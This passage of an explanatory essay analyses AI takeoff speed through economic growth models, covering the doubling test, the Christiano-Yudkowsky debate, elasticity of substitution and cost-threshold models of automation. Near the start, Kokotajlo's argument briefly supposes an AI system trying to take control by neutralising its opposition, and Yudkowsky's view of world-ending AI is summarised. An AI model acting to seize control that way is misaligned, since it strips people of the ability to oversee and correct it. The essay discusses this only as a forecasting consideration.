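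All of these forecasts are more than a year old, and the main question gained one new participant in six months, so it was evidently getting little attention. The forecasts suggest that people who have thought about the test are split, much as Christiano is.

### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Some critics accept the arithmetic but think it describes the wrong quantity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also the contact for the AI Impacts search, argues that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both a loss of control and faster growth in output, but the advances and the delays would differ. Companies around the world have to adopt a technology before it noticeably raises world output, which takes years, whereas an AI system trying to take control would only have to neutralise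 its opposition.

Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear whose institutions would shape the world. But world output was still close to its ancient trend, and its growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo grants that the parallel is far from perfect, and that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. He claims only that the two dates may be years apart, in which case a test based on output is a poor guide to when the point of no return comes, which is the date that matters.

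Metaculus users also expect a gap, although they measure it from the arrival of AGI rather than from a loss of control. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) collects forecasts of when world output will first be 25% higher than in any previous year. In March 2025 the median of 63 forecasters was 4.2 years after AGI. A quarter of the probability was on dates at least a year and a half before AGI, and another quarter was on dates 15 or more years after it.

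According to Kokotajlo, Christiano answered that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy each generation widely enough to affect growth in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but not convincing. They disagree about how long adoption takes compared with how long AI takes to improve, and neither the additive model nor the doubling test has any information about that.

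Yudkowsky goes further and doubts that growth will accelerate at all before an AI acts outside the economy altogether. In the 2021 debate he describes world output as a quantity that returns to its trend when something disturbs it. He attributes much of this to regulation. He says governments could already raise output a great deal by allowing more migration and housing but choose not to, so he expects them to obstruct houses built by AI as well.

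Yudkowsky also objects to the four-year interval itself. A slow takeoff requires that someone build AI general enough to double the world economy, and that for four years afterwards nobody build AI general enough to end the world. He sees no reason to expect such a convenient gap. He compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves entirely differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001.

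In the debate, Christiano applies the additive model to individual fields. He expects AI output in each field to rise smoothly until it matches human output, and he agrees that growth changes fairly quickly around that point, "since you are looking at (x+y) where y is growing faster than x". The speed of the change depends on how fast AI was already improving, so a crossover that takes days would require AI to have been improving at that rate beforehand. On regulation, he replies that there is still plenty to build, including factories, solar panels, robots and power lines, and that while some countries may refuse to build, it is unlikely that all of them will.

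Christiano also makes a prediction that is easier to check, that world output will very likely grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. This is a much weaker condition than the doubling test. In the additive model with non-AI output growing at 3% a year, a full year of 10% growth comes before the first one-year doubling as long as AI output grows by less than a factor of about 15 a year. If AI output tripled annually, the year of 10% growth would end about two years before the one-year doubling began. A forecaster could therefore expect a fast takeoff by the doubling test and still agree with Christiano about this warning sign.

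Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, as long as it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic year. The two did not settle on a bet, partly because Yudkowsky could win one only when the world ended. Ordinary growth up to any date fits both views, so only an acceleration could be evidence for one over the other.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, treats output as an important yardstick but prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology. Cotra's measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. This avoids some complications of GDP, including how much anyone pays for the results. It doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection, though, because it would give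 as little notice as GDP in the fast scenario Cotra describes, where physical technology hardly changes while AI software improves rapidly, and then makes centuries of progress within months.

### The trouble with the word "slow"

Even people who find the test useful complain about its labels. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024) thinks a "slow" takeoff is somewhat more likely to take less calendar time than a "fast" one, having long assumed the opposite. In a slow takeoff, people use AI to develop better AI from early on, so the gains compound for longer and powerful AI may arrive sooner. In a fast takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon proposes the labels "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have plenty of time.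 According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson also considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer.

In the worked example of the additive model, takeoff is slow and the first one-year doubling begins after 6.4 years. If AI output instead started a hundred times smaller and quadrupled every year, takeoff would be fast, but the first one-year doubling would begin later, after 8 years.

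## When AI output and other output depend on each other

The thresholds for the doubling test assume full substitution, which is rare in production. An AI system can design a block of flats, but somebody still has to pour the concrete. The formula that Hanson used to smooth his historical curves can represent this dependence, and economists use it in much of their work on AI and growth.

### The constant-elasticity formula and its cases

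The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula combines AI output A and the remainder R as

Y = (Aᵃ + Rᵃ)^(1/a), where a = 1 − 1/σ

A and R are quantities, in units chosen so that the formula needs no extra weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between the two. If AI output becomes 1% cheaper relative to the remainder, buyers raise the ratio of AI output to the remainder by about σ%. The elasticity is called "constant" because σ is the same whatever the mix.

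If each part sells for what an extra unit of it adds to total output, AI's share of spending, s, follows

s/(1 − s) = (A/R)ᵃ

The right-hand side changes by a factor of (g/h)ᵃ each year. Total growth is still an average of the growth of A and R, weighted by their shares of spending, so the result depends on whether a is positive, zero or negative.

With full substitution, σ is infinite and a is 1, so total output is the plain sum of AI and non-AI output. If σ is finite but above 1, a lies between 0 and 1. AI's share still rises to 100% and total growth rises towards AI's own rate, but the change takes 1/a times as long.

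At σ = 1, a is zero, AI's share never changes, and the formula becomes Y = Aˢ·R¹⁻ˢ, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. If AI output triples every year and AI's share is 2%, world output grows 5.2% a year forever. That is a large gain over 3%, but growth reaches the higher rate immediately and doesn't accelerate later.

When σ is below 1, a is negative and AI's share of spending shrinks even as its quantity grows rapidly, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Suppose σ is 0.5, AI starts with 10% of spending, and AI output triples every year while other output grows 3%. Total growth is 10.2% in the first year, then 5.5%, 3.9% and 3.3%. World output ends up 11% above its old path and grows at the old rate again. In the additive model, AI's share and total growth both rise over time.

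### How an elasticity of 2 changes the doubling test

When σ is 2, a is one half and the formula becomes Y = (√A + √R)². If AI output triples each year and the rest grows 3%, AI's share takes 8.2 years to go from 10% to 90%, twice as long as under plain addition. Total growth takes 5.1 years to climb from 5% to 30%, compared with 2.6 under plain addition.

The doubling test works as it did for plain addition, but with square roots. The first one-year doubling begins when √(A/R) reaches

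x = (√2 − √h)/(√g − √2)

The economy passes if

x + 1 ≥ √2·(x/g² + 1/h²)

With 3% growth in the remainder, the two sides are equal at g = 6.63. AI output therefore has to grow more than about 6.6-fold every year to produce a fast takeoff, compared with 3.2-fold under plain addition. (With no growth in the remainder, the limit is 5.6.) The same method gives the limits for other elasticities:

| Elasticity σ | Power a | Years for AI share to go from 10% to 90%, if g = 3 | Largest g that passes the doubling test |
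|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 12.3 | 13.8 |

The limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1. The power Hanson fitted to the move from farming to industry, 0.094, corresponds to an elasticity of 1.1. At that elasticity, AI output would have to grow almost 4,000-fold a year to fail the test. These figures support Christiano's remark, in his reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, that even modest complementarity slows takeoff significantly.

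However, these limits apply to the quantity of AI output, while forecasters mostly observe spending. With σ at 2, AI gets cheaper as it becomes abundant, so spending on AI relative to everything else grows only as the square root of the relative quantity. Relative spending grows about 2.5-fold a year at the limit of 6.6, compared with 3.1-fold at the additive limit. Growth of 2.8-fold a year in relative spending would imply a slow takeoff in the additive case and a fast one with σ at 2. Some dependence between the two parts makes takeoff slower for a given growth in AI output, but more abrupt for a given growth in spending on AI.

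### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and later manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

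In Aghion and colleagues' model, GDP is a CES combination of many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines perform the automated tasks and people perform the others. Automating more tasks raises the share of spending that goes to machines. Adding machines to tasks that are already automated lowers it, because their output falls in price faster than people buy more of it. Aghion and colleagues admit that economists don't know enough about automation to say which effect should be larger.

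In one of their simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year. Nearly every task ends up automated, yet machines account for only about a third of all income, and growth settles at 2% a year. So even with an elasticity below 1, growth doesn't have to return to its old rate if AI keeps automating new tasks. The two-curve formula leaves out this continuing automation because it treats A and R as fixed categories and lets only their quantities change.

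The Baumol effect might limit growth even with superintelligence. Aghion and colleagues suppose that a superintelligence raises productivity to infinity in some tasks but can't improve others much. Output then depends on the others. They point out that computers' arithmetic speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face a thermodynamic limit. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. The example is fair, but a superintelligence might also speed up innovation in physical work, a case the chapter also models, and then output would explode too. In terms of the two curves, AI would be raising h, the growth factor of the remainder, and the elasticity would matter much less.

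### The value of unlimited AI

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft marked as preliminary, calculate how much the economy would gain if some tasks became free and unlimited. They describe tasks as "weak links", because production needs all of them and the scarcest ones hold it back, and they set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. If the tasks in question account for a share s of GDP and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

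(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, Jones and Tonetti assume a third of GDP, which is half of what labour earns. Their formula gives these gains in output:

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
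| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The gain from unlimited cognitive work rises from 19%, about a good decade's growth, to infinity as the elasticity rises from 0.3 to 1. (The draft gives 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, but its formula gives 19%.) The forecast therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which is poorly measured.

The calculation also leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, they would double the labour in it. The same formula then gives a gain of 48% instead of 19%. This is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, but the size of the gain depends heavily on where the displaced workers go.

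Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a similar ceiling by splitting the economy in a different place. Kording comes from AI and neuroscience and Marinescu from economics, and they wanted to turn a disagreement about outcomes into one about parameters. Their model has an intelligence sector, covering everything that people can do virtually, and a physical sector, covering whatever needs a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Each sector uses its own capital and labour, people move to whichever pays more, and a CES formula combines the two:

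Y = [τ·Pᵖ + (1 − τ)·Iᵖ]^(1/p)

P and I are the outputs of the physical and intelligence sectors, τ is the weight on P, and p corresponds to the parameter a above. Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.2 and the elasticity at 0.6, which makes p about −0.67.

Because p is negative, the intelligence term shrinks to zero as I grows, and output approaches τ^(1/p)·P. More intelligence makes better use of trucks, classrooms and hospital beds, but adds nothing once there is no waste left to remove. With the paper's baseline values, once AI does all the intelligence work, an infinite amount of AI would produce about 3.2 times as much as the model's starting stock of AI. This figure is illustrative, because Kording and Marinescu chose τ to show an interesting path for wages, without data to determine it.

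The ceiling also holds only for a given amount of physical output. Kording and Marinescu defend treating physical output as fixed by arguing that everything else is barely changing compared with AI. The price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The assumption is reasonable for a few years, but over a longer period the ceiling rises in proportion to physical output, so the long-run forecast depends on how fast AI can help to build factories and robots.

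### Growth before full automation

Jones and Tonetti use a second model to simulate the path towards the final gain, which the ceiling on that gain doesn't determine. In this model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. They run it with two sets of numbers. In one, the historical trend in US private business continues, with machines' productivity at their tasks improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

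If AI continues the history of private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually take over every task. The resulting growth paths look the same for about 75 years, but some later explode and others sink to the rate at which people improve. The additive model has a similar problem, since very different futures share the same early data.

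In the computer-like case, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, but the path towards it is still informative. In Jones and Tonetti's rough one-equation version of this case, income rises at a rate proportional to its own size raised to the power 2.06. It grows 2.9-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, well over the doubling needed for a slow takeoff. It also grows 2.9-fold in the eight years before the first two-year doubling, because the curve has the same shape at every scale. An explosive economy can therefore pass both of Christiano's tests, which the sum of two fixed exponentials usually can't.

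The slow result depends on an uncertain measurement of how many tasks machines had taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in past years, a measurement they call "heroic". The simulation assumes their lower bound of 3.6 points for the gap in private business, but that bound falls to 0.1 if true automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT estimated.

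Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries over the coming decade and combine them in a model where prices, spending and workers all adjust. In the model, AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work. (An earlier study in the same project, *Miracle or Myth?*, gave a range of 0.25 to 0.6 points.) The Baumol effect reduces the total gain only slightly if buyers switch between industries easily enough, or if workers and capital can move freely.

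In the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci and colleagues show why the clause about movement is right, even though the Baumol effect consists of resources moving to slow industries. If workers have to stay in the fast-improving industry, its output rises further and its price has to fall further for all of it to sell. Its share of spending then drops by more than if some of the workers had left. Letting workers leave spreads the benefit, because they can move to industries that haven't improved.

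We can infer little about a takeoff from the small Baumol effect in the study, because the productivity gains in it are small too. Filippucci and colleagues calculate an industry's gain by multiplying the gain on a task where AI helps, which they set at 30%, by the share of the industry's tasks where AI can help and the share of firms that use it. A related study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), puts the share of tasks where AI can help at 50% to 80% in fields such as finance and software, and at 10% to 30% in agriculture, mining and construction. If AI can help with 60% of tasks and 40% of firms use it, an industry's productivity rises by about 7% over ten years. That barely changes the industry's share of spending. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, a share of 20% would stay above 19%.

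The 30% figure is also based on old technology. It comes from seven studies, carried out between 2020 and 2023, of customer service, coding, writing and consulting. Those studies tested AI as an assistant to a person, so they don't measure what happens when no person is needed.

### Full automation and the last bottleneck

The replies under the LessWrong post include a short dispute about whether people and AI will continue to depend on each other. Christiano thinks they clearly will, at least to some extent. One cause of this dependence is the limited length of the tasks that AI can handle, and he gives about a 30% chance that this alone is enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. If an AI system can do an afternoon's work but not a year's, people have to split the project up, check the pieces and fit them together, so more AI adds little without more of their time. This source of dependence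 weakens as AI systems learn to complete longer tasks.

Christiano also grants that arguments for low complementarity are plausible, because full automation has big advantages. For example, a business with no people in it never has to wait for someone to read a report. Another commenter believes that complementarity is low enough to ignore in practice, because "Amdahl's law severely suppresses complementarity". Without that effect, the commenter would consider a slow takeoff likely.

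Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a job. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by

1/((1 − p) + p/k)

However large k is, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Jones and Tonetti's formula has the same limit when the elasticity is one half. So the appeal to Amdahl's law looks like a mistake at first, since the law describes how much the fast part depends on the slow part.

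The commenter doesn't spell out the argument, but it makes sense as a claim about how much human-AI teams can gain. Suppose AI works a thousand times as fast as people. A job then goes about twice as fast if AI does half of it, ten times as fast if AI does 90%, 91 times as fast at 99%, and 1,000 times as fast at 100%. Teams that include people would get only a small part of the gain from full automation, so they would add little to output by comparison, and competition would push firms to remove the last person. Christiano uses "complementarity" to mean that AI and people produce more together than apart, while the commenter seems to mean that this extra output is negligible beside what AI could produce alone.

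The same arithmetic shows how a bottleneck can keep output nearly flat until its removal causes a sudden jump. Suppose AI does 99% of the work but can't do the last 1% for another five years, and its speed triples each year. Output rises only from 91 to just under 100 times its original level over those years, despite the technical progress, because the last 1% limits it. When AI finally takes over that 1%, output jumps by a factor of about 2,400. If AI had taken it over five years earlier, output would have jumped by a factor of 11.

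A bottleneck doesn't have to release abruptly, though. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of the work each year, and is so fast that its share takes almost no time. Output is then 1.7 times its original level when AI does 40% of the work, 5 times at 80% and 10 times at 90%. The first one-year doubling begins at 80%, and output has already tripled in the four years before it, so takeoff is slow. The same is true of any steady schedule that takes at least four years from start to finish. A bottleneck leads to a fast takeoff only if AI takes over the last human tasks at about the same time, after it has become far better than people at everything else.

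That could happen if the remaining tasks all depend on one missing ability, such as keeping a long project on track. It is less likely if they are as varied as Jones and Tonetti's examples, which include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. So the dispute is partly about how alike the last tasks are, which neither commenter addresses.

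Even full automation would remove only the dependence on human labour. An economy without workers would still need energy, land and materials, and its customers would still want particular things. The additive model would apply again only if AI could supply whatever people would otherwise buy from the non-AI part of the economy. An AI that did all office work but had no robots could not supply most of what Kording and Marinescu's physical sector produces.

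### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between AI output and other output, so economists use estimates for other pairs of inputs or goods. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of capital and labour. A survey of those studies supports an average of 0.3, and more recent papers find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 between the physical and intelligence sectors, based on similar research on US manufacturing, and note that no direct measurement exists. Within the intelligence sector they use 2.2, which comes from trade in similar physical goods. These substitute estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, the value that separates forecasts with a late surge from those without one.

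Computers offer a closer precedent. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), a presentation of their earlier study, Filippucci, Gal and Schief report that productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. An elasticity below 1 predicts falling shares like these.

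But the shares fell only a little. With an elasticity of 0.3, a ninefold rise in relative productivity would have cut the manufacturers' share from 2.2% to about 0.5%. The actual fall suggests an elasticity of about 0.9, ignoring trade and productivity growth elsewhere. Computers' income share gives a similar estimate. If the price of computing halves every two years, as Kording and Marinescu estimate, a drop from 4.3% to 3.0% over 25 years implies an elasticity of about 0.95.

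These numbers are consistent with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, which applies to a fixed set of tasks. As computers got cheaper, people found new uses for them, and the new uses almost made up for the falling price of the old ones. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher than 0.3 once automation can spread. The higher number applies to two curves labelled "AI" and "everything else", because AI output includes any tasks AI learns to do later.

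At 0.9 or 0.95, AI would behave like computers, with a slowly falling share and no takeoff. A forecaster who expects a surge has to believe that AI will spread to new tasks faster than computers did. Computers replaced calculation and filing, whereas AI can replace the judgement of the people who used them. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread faster, but how much faster is a guess.

Kording and Marinescu also cite the small productivity effects of AI so far. A Danish study found that workers who use chatbots save about 3% of their time, and an American survey from 2024 found savings of 1.4% across the whole workforce. These small effects are weak evidence about the elasticity, because the additive model also predicts them while AI's share is small. AI's share of world spending is a better guide. With an elasticity below 1 and a fixed range of tasks, the share would fall as AI became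 more plentiful. If the share keeps rising while the price of each task falls sharply, either buyers readily switch to AI or AI is spreading to new work faster than its existing work gets cheaper.

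## Steady technical progress and the point where AI becomes cheaper than people

The additive model doesn't explain where the growth factor of AI output comes from, or why AI takes on new kinds of work. One explanation is that firms have no reason to use AI for a task until it is cheaper than a person, however quickly it is improving, and then have a reason to use it for all of that task.

Suppose a person does a task for $100, an AI system can do it equally well for $1,600, and the AI's cost halves every year. The AI's cost falls to $800, $400 and $200 over the first three years, but AI output on this task stays at zero. After four years the two costs are equal, and soon afterwards AI does all of the work. A steady fall in cost therefore produces a sudden jump in AI output. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives the same jump for a firm that minimises its costs, as long as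 human costs stay fixed and switching to AI is almost free.

AI output can therefore rise abruptly even if the technology improves at a constant rate. In the additive model, anyone who measured AI output separately would see it growing early on. In this model, there is no AI output to measure until AI becomes cheaper than people, so the only warning is the cost of AI.

Total output doesn't jump at that moment, however. When the person and the AI both cost $100, replacing one with the other saves nothing. A year later, when the AI costs $50, the switch frees $50 worth of resources to produce something else. The gain to the whole economy starts at zero and grows as the cost of AI falls.

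### How the spread of tasks sets the pace

Tasks reach the threshold at different times, because some need far more computing than others and some of the people who do them are paid more. Take AI's cost for each task as a multiple of what a person costs. If the highest multiple is S times the lowest, and AI's costs fall by a factor f each year, the changeover from the first task to the last takes

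ln S / ln f years

If costs halve each year, f is 2. Tasks that span a 16-fold range then switch from people to AI over four years, and tasks that span a 1,000-fold range switch over about ten years.

The effect on output depends on further assumptions. Suppose that output needs every task in fixed proportions, that each task takes people equally long, and that nothing else makes the economy grow. Suppose also that the tasks lie evenly along a logarithmic scale, so that as many cross the threshold in one year as in the next. If the changeover takes n years and AI's cost halves each year relative to wages, then t years into the changeover a unit of output costs this much compared with its cost before AI:

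1 − t/n + (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)/(n·ln 2)

The first two terms cover the tasks people still do, and the last covers the tasks AI does. Output grows as this cost falls.

| Year | AI's share of tasks (16-fold range) | Growth during the year | AI's share of tasks (1,000-fold range) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 21% | 20% | 7% |
| 3 | 75% | 36% | 30% | 10% |
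| 4 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 12% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 29% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

Both economies pass the doubling test. In the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, output roughly triples with the 16-fold range and nearly quadruples with the 1,000-fold range. If costs halve each year, a range of about fivefold is enough to pass, but if costs fell tenfold each year, the range would have to be about 10,000-fold. A forecaster who knows only that the technology is improving steadily can't tell whether the economy will pass the test.

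The table also shows that the growth factor of AI output is a poor guide to later growth in this setting. In the faster changeover, AI's share of tasks rises from zero to 25% in the first year, then doubles to 50%, then grows by half to 75%. Extrapolating the early growth would greatly overstate the later growth in the number of tasks AI does.

Estimates of how fast AI's cost falls differ widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a test, and finds that it falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4, a model from 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates with a similar spread, including yearly falls of 24.5-fold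 on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

| Fall in AI's cost | Changeover, 16-fold range | Changeover, 1,000-fold range |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 1.55 years | 6.2 years | 15 years |
| Halves every 1.10 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| 9-fold a year | 15 months | 3.1 years |
| 40-fold a year | 9 months | 1.9 years |
| 900-fold a year | 5 months | 1 year |

The threshold depends on the cost of doing the same work equally well, so the fixed-score estimates suit the model better. They probably overstate how fast costs fall for whole jobs, though, because a test leaves out much of what makes a job hard. Epoch AI also warns that the steepest falls are recent and may not last. The range of tasks is even less certain than the fall in cost, and the best-known models of this mechanism assume that range instead of measuring it.

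### Hanson's economy with machine workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson built an early growth model around this threshold. In the simplest version, production uses human labour, computers and all other capital. Ordinary computers make people more productive. Machines that could replace people are possible from the start, but nobody builds them until the wages they would earn cover their cost. Computer prices fall at a constant rate throughout, and the model has no date at which machine intelligence is invented.

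Steady growth in this economy is

(a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, n is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour, other capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, with general technology growing 1% a year, population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. The result is growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years.

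Once machines can profitably replace people, firms can manufacture labour. Labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, raising γ to 0.27, so computer prices matter more than ten times as much as before. Firms can also reinvest output in more machine workers, whereas the human population grew at its own slow rate. Growth rises to 45% a year, with output doubling every 18 months.

The 45% is an instantaneous rate, equal to about 57% over a full year, so output growing steadily at this rate takes more than a year to double. By the doubling test this would be a slow takeoff, but the result is very sensitive to the exponents. If the three exponents are 20% larger, and general technology grows more slowly to keep the earlier growth rate about the same, the new doubling time is less than six months, because the denominator falls from 0.23 to 0.08. In a variant where technology improves with experience of production,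 lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

Keeping some work for people has a milder effect. If human-only jobs preserve a fifth of labour's original exponent, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In the simplest version, all jobs reach the threshold together, which Hanson considers unrealistic. In a second version, people's advantage over computers varies along a continuum of jobs. Computers do every job where that advantage is below a moving border, and people do the rest. In one example, people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, computers go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

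If wages stayed constant, a threefold range would take only 3.2 years at that rate of price decline. The changeover takes longer because displaced people crowd into the remaining jobs and their wages fall, by about a quarter over the four years according to Hanson's equations. Lower wages make people harder to undercut, but in this example they slow the changeover only modestly.

Hanson called these estimates conservative because technology in the main model improves at fixed rates, however large the economy becomes. Other assumptions favor rapid growth, since capital never wears out and new machines start work as soon as someone pays for them. Hanson also noted that his growth-mode extrapolation had pointed to a transition around 2025. That date has passed, and world growth is still near 3%.

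### Factories that were not worth building

The industrial revolution is a similar case without AI. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) explains it with two ways of making the same good. (Gary Hansen is not the Robin Hanson of the previous model.) The "Malthus" technology, which stands for family farms, needs land, labour and capital. The "Solow" technology, which stands for factories, needs only labour and capital. The *American Economic Review* published the final paper in 2002.

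Total output is the plain sum of farm and factory output, as in the additive model. Unlike in the additive model, workers and capital can leave one part for the other. Factories start production only when their productivity exceeds

(r/θ)^θ · (w/(1 − θ))^(1−θ)

Here w is the wage and r the rental price of capital in a purely farming economy, and θ is capital's share in factories. The expression is the cost of the labour and capital a factory would need. It stays constant in the farming economy because population growth absorbs every improvement and keeps wages flat. Factory technology keeps improving, so it must eventually exceed this cost.

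The 1998 version divides time into periods of 35 years. Farm productivity grows by a factor of 1.032 per period and factory productivity by 1.518, or about 0.1% and 1.2% a year. Labour's share of income is 0.6 in both technologies. Capital's share is 0.1 on farms and 0.4 in factories, and land's share is the remaining 0.3 on farms. For the first several periods nobody uses the factory technology and output per worker stays flat. Once factories become profitable, farming's share of capital and labour takes three generations to fall below 1%.

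The changeover is gradual even though both technologies make an identical good. When workers leave the farms, each remaining worker has more land and produces more, so farming stays worthwhile for a declining number of people. As with wages in Hanson's model, the old method becomes more competitive as it shrinks.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, simplify the model so that labour is the only input that moves. In their equations, growth is still at its earlier rate when factories start, and then rises gradually. The share of workers in farming falls at a constant rate, so they could project recent farm employment backwards to estimate when the transition began, which gives 1812 for the United Kingdom and 1875 for the United States. Growth in output per person, which the method did not use as an input, was higher and rising after those dates. This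 is good evidence that growth rises slowly after the threshold rather than jumping at it.

In *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (2020), Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk apply the same model to English data from 1245 onwards. In their simulation, the new process uses 31% of capital and 12% of labour in the period starting in 1745. It uses more than 95% of capital by 1870 and more than 95% of labour by 1895. They chose the productivity of the new process so that firms would first adopt it in 1745, so the simulation can't explain the timing of the industrial revolution.

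A transition to AI would resemble the one in the 1998 simulation more in shape than in length. In the simulation, factory technology improves about 3.5-fold during the three generations of changeover. If the cost of AI halved every year, AI would improve that much in 22 months. But people would still have to build the data centres, power stations and robots, and falling computing costs don't directly shorten the time this takes.

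### Task complexity in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and centres its model on how they are distributed by complexity, which roughly means the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a complexity frontier that rises exponentially. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the simulations.

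The same steady advance of the frontier gives very different results depending on how many tasks lie ahead of it:

| Scenario | Tasks still left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
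| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output grows about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. The two AGI scenarios spread tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the worked example above. Their changeovers take 20 and 5 years. These lengths are assumptions of the model, not results, and come from a public estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. If the frontier doubled every six months, as the computing used to train leading AI systems had been doing, it would cover a 1,000-fold range of tasks in five years and a trillion-fold range in twenty.

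Wages collapse when people stop being scarce, which happens once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The simulations start with K at 4.6, L at 1 and machines able to do 61% of tasks, which puts the threshold at 82%. Beyond it, too few human-only tasks remain to occupy everyone, so people compete directly with machines and their wage falls to the return on a machine. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because the economy builds enough capital to make people scarce again.

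Faster progress in AI brings the takeoff forward but doesn't change the long-run growth rate of 18%. That rate equals (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is the productivity of capital (0.5), ρ is people's impatience (0.04), δ is the rate at which capital wears out (0.1), and η measures people's reluctance to postpone consumption (2). At 18%, output doubles about every four years and never in one year, so this too is a slow takeoff.

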